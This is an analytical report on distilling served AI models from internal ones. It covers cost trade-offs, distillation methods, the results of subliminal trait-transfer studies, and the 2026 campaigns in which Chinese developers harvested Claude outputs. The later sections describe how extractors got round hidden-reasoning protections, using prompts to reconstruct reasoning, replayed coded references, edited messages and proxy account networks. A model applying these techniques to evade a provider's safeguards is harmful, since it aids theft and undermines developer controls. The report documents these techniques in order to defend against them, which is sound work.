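DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 3.8 times as many active parameters as V4-Flash, but V4-Flash matches it on reasoning tasks when given more computing time. If V4-Flash uses nearly four times as many tokens to match V4-Pro, it saves no computation on those tasks.

Differences of this size occur in practice. CloudZero, which sells software for tracking cloud costs, compares Anthropic's Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2, which is 20% cheaper per token. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis found that at the highest effort setting, Fable 5.2 cost $26.54 per task and Fable 5.1 cost $12.99, so the newer model must have used roughly two and a half times as many tokens. The stronger model used more tokens here, so the example doesn't show that small models generally use more. When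 Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that the model used tokens more efficiently than earlier Claude models and led a difficult coding test even at medium effort. If a teacher saves tokens in this way, the case for serving the student is weaker. A developer can find out whether the student is cheaper only by measuring the cost per finished task, including failed attempts, on its own customers' work.

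### Scarce computing capacity

A shortage of chips gives a developer a financial reason to keep a large model from the public. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to selected partners for $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times its price for Opus 4.6. The Economist, in *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are locking up their latest models* (2026), took the price as a sign that Mythos put a much heavier load on Anthropic's machines. The company was already limiting how much customers could use Claude at busy times. A restricted release let it admit customers only as capacity allowed.

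The Economist described a commercial benefit of withholding a model, in addition to protection from distillation. Independent applications such as Cursor, a coding tool that lets customers switch between different companies' models, can't offer the withheld model, so some of their customers may move to the developer's own tools.

A high price doesn't prove a high running cost, though, because it may also include a premium for exclusivity or be meant to limit demand. Nine weeks later, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at $10 and $50, and told partners to expect Mythos 5 to be comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives starting prices of $8 and $40 for the latest version. CloudZero's figures imply that Fable 5.2 costs twice as much per token as Opus 5.5, so the price ratio between Anthropic's two most expensive lines has fallen from five to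 two. Lower running costs probably explain some of the drop, but Anthropic hasn't published them.

When a developer has a fixed number of chips, whether it earns more from the teacher or the student depends on how the two models compare in price and in computing per token. In the illustrative example, each token from the teacher takes up capacity that could have produced ten from the student, so the developer earns more by serving the student unless customers pay at least ten times as much for the teacher's tokens. If the teacher needed only three times as much computing and sold for five times the price, the developer would earn more by serving the teacher. Outsiders know that Mythos Preview cost customers five times as much as Opus 4.6 but not how much more computing it took, so they can't tell whether the restriction made or lost money.

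A chip shortage can also influence which models a developer builds. *The Open Road* (2025), a blog post from November, reposts a summary of an interview with the OpenAI researcher Łukasz Kaiser. According to the summary, OpenAI moved chips from training to serving after ChatGPT became popular, and turned to more efficient models for economic reasons. Large models, with distillation, were expected to return in 2026 as more chips arrived. A reposted summary is weak evidence of what Kaiser said, but a company short of chips for serving would have good reason to act this way.

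Developers have other ways to cope with a shortage. Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscriptions for the first two weeks and planned to charge separately after that, until it had enough capacity. In October 2026, according to Rijo, Google limited free Gemini accounts to Flash-Lite, its lightest model, and offered the new Gemini 4 Argon to consumers only on paid plans. Google gave no reason for limiting the free accounts. Measures like these reduce demand but keep the stronger model on sale, so its weights stay on serving machines. A shortage is also temporary, so a developer that withholds a model only for lack of chips will want to sell it once new data centers open, unless its own staff need the extra capacity.

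### The pressure to sell the best model

Developers have very large computing bills. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. An internal model can help pay for this indirectly, by speeding up research or teaching models that the company sells, but it brings in no revenue from customers. It also loses value quickly, because customers will pay a premium for the best model only until a rival matches it, and each month the company delays selling the model uses up part of that time.

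According to Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Anthropic and OpenAI have together lost tens of billions of dollars building leading models, which developers of open models, mainly in China, then distill and turn into cheap commodities. On this view, releasing a model shortens the developer's own lead, which is a reason to withhold it. But withholding the model also gives up the revenue from serving it, so the case for withholding is strongest when rivals can copy a model quickly and the developer can earn a lot from using it internally.

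Customers have little reason to accept a weaker model for their hardest work to save on tokens. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's lead over its other models grew with the length and complexity of the task. In early testing, the payments company Stripe used it to make a change throughout a 50-million-line codebase in one day. Stripe estimated that the change would have taken a team more than two months by hand. These claims come from a launch announcement, which presents the model at its best. Even so, doubling the token price would matter little to a customer who saves months of engineers' pay.

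Customers can also leave. Rijo cites estimates from the research firm Comscore that ChatGPT's share of US prompts to seven AI assistants fell from 70% in January 2026 to 50% in June, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. Comscore didn't publish margins of error, and the shift doesn't show that people were looking for a stronger model, but it suggests that a company can lose much of its share within months. The risk is smaller when competitors also hold back their strongest models. Google at first offered Gemini 4 Carbon, which its chief executive called its strongest frontier model, only to trusted cyber defenders. Customers looking elsewhere for that level of ability would have found that Anthropic and OpenAI restricted some of their cyber models too.

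A developer might replace the lost revenue by using its best model in its own products. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that this would give AI companies a strong chance of building the best products on the market, but would probably demolish their API revenue. If the product runs on the withheld model, the developer also gives up much of the security benefit, as it would with a restricted release. To keep the weights off the machines that serve outsiders, it would have to use the model only to create the product, then run the product on something else.

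### Strong models that cost less to train

Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that these include models that set new performance records, and that Kaplan credits fast progress in algorithms. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) quotes a similar statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who added that some models took considerably less. According to backslashN, the figure covers both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Nesov points out in the same discussion that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since the statement covers only "most" models.

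The amount of compute used to train a model doesn't determine how much the model costs to serve. By the 6ND formula, 10^26 operations could train a model with about 830 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens, or one with about 170 billion on 100 trillion. The larger model would cost about five times as much per token to serve. Some improvements make a given level of ability cheaper to serve. Reinforcement learning, for example, can make a model more capable without adding weights, so the cost per token need not rise, although the model may write longer answers.

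Better algorithms reduce the student's advantage even when they help both models equally. If the developer can halve the size of both models without making either worse, the student still breaks even after 29 trillion tokens, but each token saves half as much. The revenue lost by not selling the teacher does not shrink in the same way. If only the teacher gets smaller, the break-even point rises, as the earlier table shows.

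Cheaper training leaves the developer less to recover from each model, which makes withholding one more affordable. But it also lets rivals reach the same level for less, so a withheld model stays ahead for a shorter time. Nesov guesses that even with the newest methods, a rival would need about 10^26 operations to match Fable 5, which would keep out small companies but not other large ones. Anthropic's total spending has kept growing about fourfold a year, so cheaper individual models have not removed the need for revenue.

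### Where cost and confidentiality agree

High request volume, a student much smaller than its teacher, and similar token use by the two models all favor making a student. None of these is a reason to withhold the teacher from sale. Google, for example, sold Gemini 1.5 Pro alongside its student, Flash. Selling both earns more than selling only the student as long as customers will pay more for the teacher than it costs to run and the developer has chips to spare.

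Withholding the teacher is more profitable than serving it in two situations. In the first, chips are scarce and the developer earns more per operation by serving the student. In the second, demand for the teacher is too low to cover the cost of the machines, testing and safeguards that a public release requires. This can happen when the student is nearly as good, or when the teacher is very large and only slightly better than models already on sale. In either situation, the developer can keep its strongest weights off serving machines at no extra cost.

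In other situations, withholding the teacher costs money, and the developer can estimate how much. Suppose customers would buy a trillion tokens a month from the teacher, at a profit of $10 per million. Withholding it then forgoes $10 million a month. If serving the student on the freed chips would earn $4 million a month, the net cost is $6 million, plus whatever the company loses when customers who want the best model take all their business elsewhere. The developer can weigh that total against the harm a theft would do and how much withholding the teacher reduces the chance of one.

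These conditions can change within a few months if new chips arrive, a rival releases a stronger model or a better algorithm makes the teacher cheaper to run. A developer that withholds its teacher only to save money will then have reason to release it. Anyone judging this arrangement as a security measure should ask whether the developer has committed to keeping the weights internal even after doing so becomes expensive.

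## How a served model is distilled from an internal one

To distill a served model from an internal one, a developer chooses a teacher and a student size, has the teacher write or score training data, trains the student, and then tests for what the student failed to learn. The strongest internal model doesn't always produce the best student.

### Choosing the teacher

In several experiments, a stronger teacher made the student no better or even worse, a result researchers call the capacity gap. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, trained a student with 1.7 billion parameters under 24 teachers. Among the teachers with the most training, one the same size as the student raised its accuracy on 15 benchmarks by an average of 4.3% over ordinary training. A teacher with 3.8 billion parameters raised it by 3.5%, and one with 8 billion by 2.8%. The two larger teachers helped more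 with predicting text like the training data, so which teacher is best depends on what the developer measures.

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, found a similar pattern in mathematics. A student with 0.5 billion parameters reached 40.8% accuracy with a 3-billion-parameter teacher, 39.0% with a 7-billion one and 37.7% with a 14-billion one. A 14-billion-parameter student improved with every increase in teacher size, from 77.7% to 87.3%. The researchers trained each student-teacher pair only once, so differences of one or two percentage points may be noise.

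In other cases, the larger teacher did no harm but wasted computing. In *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter student learned about as much from a 4-billion-parameter teacher as from a 14-billion-parameter one. According to *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026), when students learned from teachers' written reasoning, teachers with 671 billion and 235 billion parameters were often less effective than one with 32 billion. The same experiments revealed no simple rule for pairing teachers and students by size or model family.

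The students in these experiments had at most 14 billion parameters, and most had far fewer. Nobody has published a comparable test with a student as large as the ones that leading developers probably serve, so the size of the gap at that scale is unknown. A developer can still compare a mid-sized teacher with its strongest model. If the mid-sized teacher works as well, using it costs less and lets the developer keep the strongest weights off the machines used for distillation.

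### The distillation scaling law

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), from Apple and Oxford, is the most thorough attempt to predict how a teacher affects its student. The researchers trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. In separate experiments, they varied the students' size and training data with six fixed teachers, varied the teachers with four fixed students, and paired ten teachers with students of five sizes. To isolate the teacher's effect, they trained the students only on the teacher's probabilities, not on the actual next token.

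They fitted a formula to 697 results. It predicts the student's loss, the measure of next-token prediction on the OpenAI and Anthropic charts, for which lower is better:

L_student = L_teacher + L_teacher^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_teacher ÷ (d₁ × L_ordinary))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β)^γ

N is the number of parameters in the student, excluding those that only convert tokens into numbers. D is the number of tokens the student trains on. L_ordinary is the loss the same student would reach by ordinary training on the same amount of data. The remaining letters are constants the researchers estimated from their results.

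The student's loss is the teacher's loss plus a shortfall, the long product after the plus sign. The last factor in that product shrinks as the student gets larger or sees more data. The first two grow as the teacher's loss falls, because a better teacher is harder to imitate. Beyond some point, the shortfall grows faster than the teacher's loss falls. The formula fits the results to within about 1%. The teacher's size and training data affect the prediction only through the teacher's loss, so the predicted student loss is the same for a small teacher with long training and a large one with short training if the two teachers have equal losses.

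The published constants give these predictions for a student with 1 billion parameters:

| Student's training tokens | Loss after ordinary training | With a teacher at 2.2 | With a teacher at 2.0 | With a teacher at 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 2.37 | 2.32 | 2.28 | 2.26 |
| 512 billion | 2.16 | 2.22 | 2.15 | 2.18 |

With 20 billion tokens, all of these teachers help, and the strongest helps most. With 512 billion, the weakest teacher holds the student back, and the strongest is worse than ordinary training. (A loss of 1.8 is slightly beyond the range the researchers tested.) Busbridge and colleagues proved in a simplified mathematical model that a stronger teacher can produce a worse student when it devotes some of its capacity to patterns the student is too small to represent, at the expense of patterns the student could have learned.

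The law covers pretraining on web text. The models scored near chance on harder tests of mathematics and general knowledge, so the results provide little evidence about how reasoning transfers. In later training, a teacher's score may not be enough to predict how well it teaches. Bao and colleagues distilled mathematical skill after pretraining and found that a smaller teacher taught better than a larger one with the same score.

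### Choosing the student's size

The developer's serving budget limits the student's size. Within that limit, a larger student usually learns more from the same teacher, and it can also make use of a better one. In the scaling law, the loss of the best teacher for a given student falls steadily as the student grows, so it makes sense to choose the student's size first and then a teacher to match.

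Small trials can help with both choices. Bao and colleagues fitted their own formula to small models, and it predicted the peak accuracy of the largest ones to within one percentage point. The formula treats any teacher larger than the student as if it were the student's size. This approximation reflects how little the students gained from larger teachers.

### When distillation beats ordinary training

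Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation is more efficient than ordinary pretraining only under two conditions. The compute or data used to train the student must stay below a threshold that rises with the student's size, and the developer must already have the teacher or have other uses for it.

The table shows that distillation helps less when the student trains on more data. With 20 billion tokens, a teacher with a loss of 2.0 improves the student by 0.09, but with 512 billion the improvement is only about 0.01. Ordinary training eventually reaches the best result a model of that size can achieve, and distillation can't exceed it. Because small models are cheap to serve, developers often train them on far more data than usual, and those models gain least from distillation in pretraining. They may still gain from it in later stages.

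A developer with an internal model is well placed to meet the condition on the teacher. If a company trains a teacher only to produce one student, the teacher's training uses compute that could have gone into the student. Busbridge and colleagues found that, in this case, ordinary training always produces a better student for the same total compute. A company that already uses the teacher for coding and research would have trained it anyway. The only extra compute it needs for the teacher is to run it on the student's data, which was the largest item in the earlier break-even example.

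### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Developers can distill a model by training the student to match the teacher's full output probabilities, by training it on answers the teacher has generated, or by having the teacher score the student's own attempts.

The original distillation method trains the smaller model to match the larger model's output probabilities. A language model gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, then converts the logits into probabilities. Hinton and colleagues divided the logits by a temperature, T, before converting them. At T = 1 the probabilities are unchanged, and a higher T makes them more even, so differences among the unlikely answers affect training more.

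The student's loss has two parts:

loss = (1 − λ) × CE + λ × T² × KL

CE is the cross-entropy, −ln of the probability the student assigns to the correct token at T = 1. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities, q, are from the teacher's, p, with both softened at temperature T. It is the sum of p × ln(p ÷ q) over all possible tokens, and it is zero when p and q match. The weight λ sets how much the student learns from the teacher versus the correct token.

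Suppose the text so far is "The cat slept on the", the next word is "sofa", and there are only three candidates. The teacher's logits are 4, 2 and 0, the student's are 2, 0 and 1, and the temperature is 2.

| Candidate | Teacher, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 2 | Student, T = 1 | Student, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sofa | 0.867 | 0.665 | 0.665 | 0.506 |
| rug | 0.117 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.186 |
| moon | 0.016 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.307 |

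The cross-entropy is −ln 0.665 = 0.41. The divergence between the two T = 2 columns is 0.138, and multiplying it by T² gives 0.55. With λ at 0.8, the loss is 0.2 × 0.41 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.52.

The two parts of the loss have opposite effects on the logit for "rug". The cross-entropy treats "rug" and "moon" as equally wrong and lowers both logits. The divergence raises "rug" and lowers "moon", because the teacher assigns more probability to a cat being on a rug than on the moon. With these weights the divergence has the larger effect on "rug", so its logit goes up.

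The factor T² keeps the two parts in balance. Without it, raising the temperature would weaken the teacher's effect on the student's weights roughly in proportion to 1/T².

Hinton and colleagues used a temperature of 20 for handwritten digits, but Busbridge and colleagues got the best language models at 1 and found that temperatures above 3 made them worse. They suggest that language needs less softening because a sentence can reasonably continue in many ways, and the teacher's probabilities already show this. Findings on λ differ. Busbridge and colleagues found that learning from the teacher alone worked about as well as the best mixture, except with weak teachers, while Lu and Liu generally got better results from a mixture.

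To train a student to match the teacher's probabilities, the developer needs those probabilities for every token of the training text. It can run the teacher alongside the training job, or run it beforehand and store the outputs. Busbridge and colleagues calculated that, with a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, the probabilities for 2 trillion tokens of text would fill about 260 petabytes. Keeping only the 128 most likely tokens at each position would reduce this to about 1.5 petabytes. This truncation made the student noticeably worse, but adding the ordinary cross-entropy with a weight of 0.3 brought the student's loss back to within 0.01 of the original. *Let the Data Decide* (2026) describes the same kind of truncation.

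A teacher's stored outputs can also train several students. *Rec-Distill* (Ding, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at ByteDance in which one large teacher saves its predictions and any number of smaller models train on them. Those models recommend content and advertisements, but the arrangement would also work for language models. It lets the developer keep the teacher's weights on separate machines from the students' training jobs.

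### Training on written answers

The simplest method is to give the teacher a large set of questions, collect its answers, and train the student to predict those answers token by token. The loss is ordinary cross-entropy on the teacher's text instead of human text. DeepSeek made its six smaller R1 models this way.

This method requires only the teacher's text, so rivals can use it too. The teacher and student can have different vocabularies. The developer can discard wrong answers before training and shut the teacher down once it has generated enough text.

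Text carries less information than probabilities. In the example above, the student would usually get only the word "sofa" and would need many similar sentences to learn that "rug" is more plausible than "moon". The student is also trained only on text the teacher wrote. In use, it has to continue from its own words, including mistakes that the teacher's answers may never contain.

### Scoring the student's own attempts

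On-policy distillation deals with that problem by having the student write the text. The student attempts a task, and the teacher reads the attempt and computes the probability it would have given each token. In the version Bao and colleagues describe, each token earns a reward:

reward = ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability)

If the student chose a token with a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives that token 0.05, the reward is ln(0.05 ÷ 0.5), or about −2.3, and training makes that choice less likely. The reward is positive when the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student did. The student thus gets a correction at every step of its own reasoning, even in a failed attempt. According to Bao and colleagues, leading developers now widely use this method after pretraining.

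On average, this reward reduces reverse KL, the divergence with the two models' roles swapped. The classic loss mainly penalizes a student for missing tokens to which the teacher gives high probability, while reverse KL mainly penalizes it for choosing tokens to which the teacher gives low probability. In pretraining, Busbridge and colleagues got better results with the classic loss, reaching a loss of 2.42 against 2.70 with reverse KL.

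The developer has to run the teacher throughout training, because the student's attempts don't exist in advance and change as the student improves. Scoring an attempt takes the teacher less compute than writing one, since it can process the whole attempt in one pass. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) notes that the standard method also assumes that the teacher and student share a vocabulary. The paper's own version gives weight to the teacher's preferences only when following them improves the student's results, and trains the student against them when they make the results worse.

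A student model can become less accurate even as it agrees more with its teacher. In some of Bao and colleagues' runs, the student's accuracy peaked and then fell while its reward kept rising. A developer should therefore test the student on separate tasks to decide when to stop training.

| Method | What the teacher supplies | Must the teacher run during training? | Shared vocabulary needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
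| Matching probabilities | Probabilities for existing text | No, if the developer stores them | Normally yes |
| Written answers | Text | No | No |
| On-policy distillation | Probabilities for the student's own text | Yes | Normally yes |

### Testing what the student lost

A useful test compares three models: the teacher, the student, and a model of the student's size trained without a teacher. Ding and colleagues calculate the share of the teacher's advantage that the student gained:

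share gained = (student − untaught model) ÷ (teacher − untaught model)

In an early speech recognition experiment by Hinton and colleagues, a model trained without a teacher reached 58.9% accuracy, a group of ten models acting together as the teacher reached 61.1%, and the student reached 60.8%. The student therefore achieved about 86% of the teacher's gain over the untaught model.

A single figure for the share of the teacher's performance that a student retains can hide large losses on some tasks. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) criticizes the common assumption that a student has kept the relevant ability if it matches its teacher on the main test. The developer should calculate the share separately for each kind of task that customers depend on.

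Reasoning seems to transfer better than facts, at least late in training. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) covers mid-training, the stage between general pretraining and the final training of a product. With teachers of up to 13 billion parameters, standard distillation made a 1-billion-parameter student better at reasoning but worse at recalling facts than ordinary training did. The larger teachers knew more facts than the student, so gaps in the teacher's knowledge can't fully explain the weaker recall. Distillation during pretraining could improve both abilities, and a modified method reduced the tradeoff in mid-training.

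*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) tests the difference more directly. The teachers and the student were built from the same starting model, and each teacher had learned a set of new facts, a new skill (following branching chains of facts), both or neither. One teacher recalled all the new facts but solved only 0.6% of the branching problems, while another solved all the problems but had learned none of the facts. Students picked up the skill but not the facts. A likely reason is that a student that hasn't learned a fact almost never writes it, so the teacher has almost no correct attempts to reward. If so, a developer that wants the served model to have the internal model's knowledge should include written answers or documents in the training data.

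The type of teacher also affects the student's performance. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) compares students with fewer than 1 billion parameters. A student whose teacher was trained to reason scored 76.2 on basic checks of its summaries, while a student whose teacher was not scored 57.0. The choice of teacher made little difference to sorting texts into categories. Both teachers scored about 68 on that task, and their students scored between 55 and 58. A third student, with a larger teacher and extra synthetic data, scored 66.3 at sorting but wrote slightly worse summaries than the reasoning teacher's student. A developer could use different teachers for different tasks, as DeepSeek did with its specialists.

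A student can also learn things that the developer tried to leave out. Hinton and colleagues removed every picture of the digit 3 from a student's training data. After they adjusted a single number to correct the student's bias against answering "3", it recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s only from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits. A language model is far more complex, but a developer still has to test the student for a dangerous ability and shouldn't assume that removing the subject from the training questions keeps the ability out.

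### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from seemingly unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instructed a teacher to love a particular animal and then asked it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discarded answers that contained anything but numbers, trained a student on 10,000 of the remaining lists, and asked it questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" When the chosen animal was the wolf, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% before training to 50.4% in the best case with the model's standard instructions.

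In the original study, the effect appeared only when teacher and student started from the same model. Cloud and colleagues also proved that if the two share their starting weights, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights toward the teacher's. This holds whatever the outputs are about, so removing suspicious text may not help.

Later experiments show that the effect is stronger when teacher and student start from the same model, but that a shared start isn't strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small models on number lists from teachers with a favorite animal and compared them with control students whose teachers had none. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students favored the animal more than any control did, and the median gap over matched controls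 was 35.3 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and training data order, only 19% did, and the median gap was 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also reports much weaker transfer between different models.

In Tang and colleagues' experiments with on-policy distillation, by contrast, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and students that shared the teacher's starting model had no consistent advantage. Much of this transfer occurred because the teacher's probabilities favored the animal's name, even though the text never mentioned it. When the researchers excluded animal names from the loss, the transfer fell sharply.

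Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues saw it when they trained a small add-on to the weights, a technique called LoRA, but not when they trained all the weights. It also mostly disappeared when they changed the student's standard instructions between training and testing. Tang and colleagues saw the effect when training all the weights, but in a model with only 160 million parameters. Most of these experiments involve harmless preferences in small models, so they don't show how often a serious fault would pass from a large internal model to a served one.

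A much smaller student normally can't share its teacher's starting weights, which makes strong transfer of the teacher's traits through written answers less likely. The risk is greater when a developer trains several specialists from one model and then distills them back into it, or when it uses on-policy distillation. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee et al., 2026) proposes a way to look for a trait without knowing what it is. The developer trains copies of one model on different datasets from the same teacher and looks for a nearly identical weight change in all of them. Exaggerating that change can reveal the trait, and subtracting it can remove it. The method worked for animal preferences, but it always finds some common change, even when there is no trait, so the developer still has to examine the result. The developer should also give the student a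 full set of safety tests, even if the teacher passed them.

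## What the served model still gives away

A developer that keeps its teacher internal still exposes the student. Rivals can train on the text the student writes for customers, and thieves can copy its weights from the machines that serve it.

### How a rival trains on outputs

Customers can normally distill a served model only by training on its written answers. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert at Interconnects, notes that APIs don't reveal the information needed for the classic method, which matches the model's probabilities. A rival can also use the served model to write practice tasks for reinforcement learning or to grade the attempts of the model it is training.

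Rivals especially want the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Developers usually hide this text or show customers only a summary, and distillers look for ways around that. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Claude's API also gave customers coded references to its hidden reasoning, which it used to keep track of that reasoning between requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, later saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full text.

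Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so developers there buy access from proxy services. These resellers spread requests over many fraudulent accounts and replace any that Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Some resellers also save their customers' conversations and sell them, so a rival can train on a model's outputs without sending it a request. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought such transcripts.

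### The campaigns of 2026

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September it reported further campaigns by seven Chinese developers and said Alibaba's was the largest it had measured.

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
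|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No new count |
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count |

Anthropic detected MiniMax's first campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A release lag therefore protects a model's outputs until launch and for about a day afterward.

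Anthropic traced the February campaigns through IP addresses, payment patterns and request metadata, which in DeepSeek's case led to specific researchers. Its announcement describes this evidence but doesn't include the records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused. In September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made similar accusations in a joint advisory that named all three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Zhipu.

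None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on the country's AI development. China's commerce ministry called them "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). In June, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times had published a longer rebuttal, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). It quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, as saying that distillation is common throughout the industry and that Anthropic wants to hold China back. These replies question the accusers' motives but don't explain the traffic Anthropic recorded.

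### How much the rival gains

The US agencies and independent analysts disagree about how much distillation contributes to Chinese models. The advisory calls distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the six companies build their models. It also says that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure leaves out what the company spent acquiring other models' outputs.

Lambert was more skeptical in his reaction to Anthropic's February announcement. He expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect. He estimated that Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges together came to 150 to 400 billion tokens, which he thought could meaningfully improve the later stages of training. The team behind the open model Olmo 3, which included Lambert, had used 20 billion tokens of example answers. He still didn't consider distillation crucial to the Chinese developers' abilities, but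 he was judging only the February campaigns. At the same length per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to at least 1.5 trillion tokens.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether distillation can make up for having a tenth of the leaders' computing power. It concludes, from evidence it calls patchy, that distillation probably narrows the gap severalfold but doesn't close it. Its main example is the small R1 models that DeepSeek built from Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Distillation matched the results of several times more pretraining compute on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions, and more than a hundred times more on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Such different results suggest that a narrow test can greatly exaggerate the benefit. In a broader comparison, Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth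 as many tokens. Distillation was only one of the methods its developers used, so it can explain at most a sixfold saving.

A rival also loses more of the teacher's ability the smaller it makes its own model:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
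| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Reinforcement learning further limits what a rival gains from distillation. Lambert notes that most of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into generating the model's own attempts, which can't come from another company's model. A rival that distills Claude still needs chips and practice environments to train a leading model.

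### Similar answers and proof of copying

Similar behavior is weak evidence that one company copied another's model, just as it is weak evidence that a company distilled one of its own models from another. A model may write like Claude, or even call itself Claude, because its training data included chatbot answers that people had posted online. Developers also reach the same abilities through similar research. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several other companies built reasoning models within months, and Epoch AI notes that some used several times less training compute.

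Anthropic found that Moonshot had secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and shown them the answers as the work of its own model, Kimi. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. A comparison of Kimi with Claude at that time may therefore have used Claude's answers for both models.

Account records are better evidence because they can show that a company systematically collected a model's outputs, but not how much of a later model's ability came from them. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the collected data, which only the accused companies could do for their own models.

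### Defending the outputs

Anthropic's working definition of a successful distillation attack has two parts, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the Anthropic report of that name. The attacker must collect roughly 10,000 or more transcripts, and training on them must produce a real gain on agentic tests that Anthropic considers high-risk, in coding, offensive cybersecurity and biology. Even DeepSeek's first campaign collected 15 times that number. Under this definition, a defense can succeed by making the transcripts less useful, even if it can't stop attackers from collecting them.

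Summarizing the model's reasoning is the main defense of this kind. A second model writes the summary, and the customer sees only that. Anthropic also has a small model, Haiku 4.5, paraphrase notes of 50 to 500 tokens that Claude writes between tool calls. To test these defenses, Anthropic trained other models on the resulting transcripts. The defenses clearly reduced how much those models gained in coding and cybersecurity, but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic described the defenses as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to bypass them.

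*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, gives figures from a later test. Student models trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while those trained on summaries of it scored 71.8%. The article doesn't give the student model's score before distillation, so it is unclear what share of the gain summarizing removed. Still, the 71.8% score suggests that a rival can get a capable coding model by training on summaries.

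Developers have also made the hidden reasoning harder to extract. Attackers often edit an earlier message in a conversation and then ask the model to repeat its earlier reasoning. Anthropic now prevents API accounts opened after August 31, 2026 from making such edits with its newest models. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI's API deletes the stored reasoning when a customer changes an earlier message. In OpenAI's internal tests, 54.0% of attempts to extract reasoning succeeded against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% succeeded against GPT-6.2 Astra.

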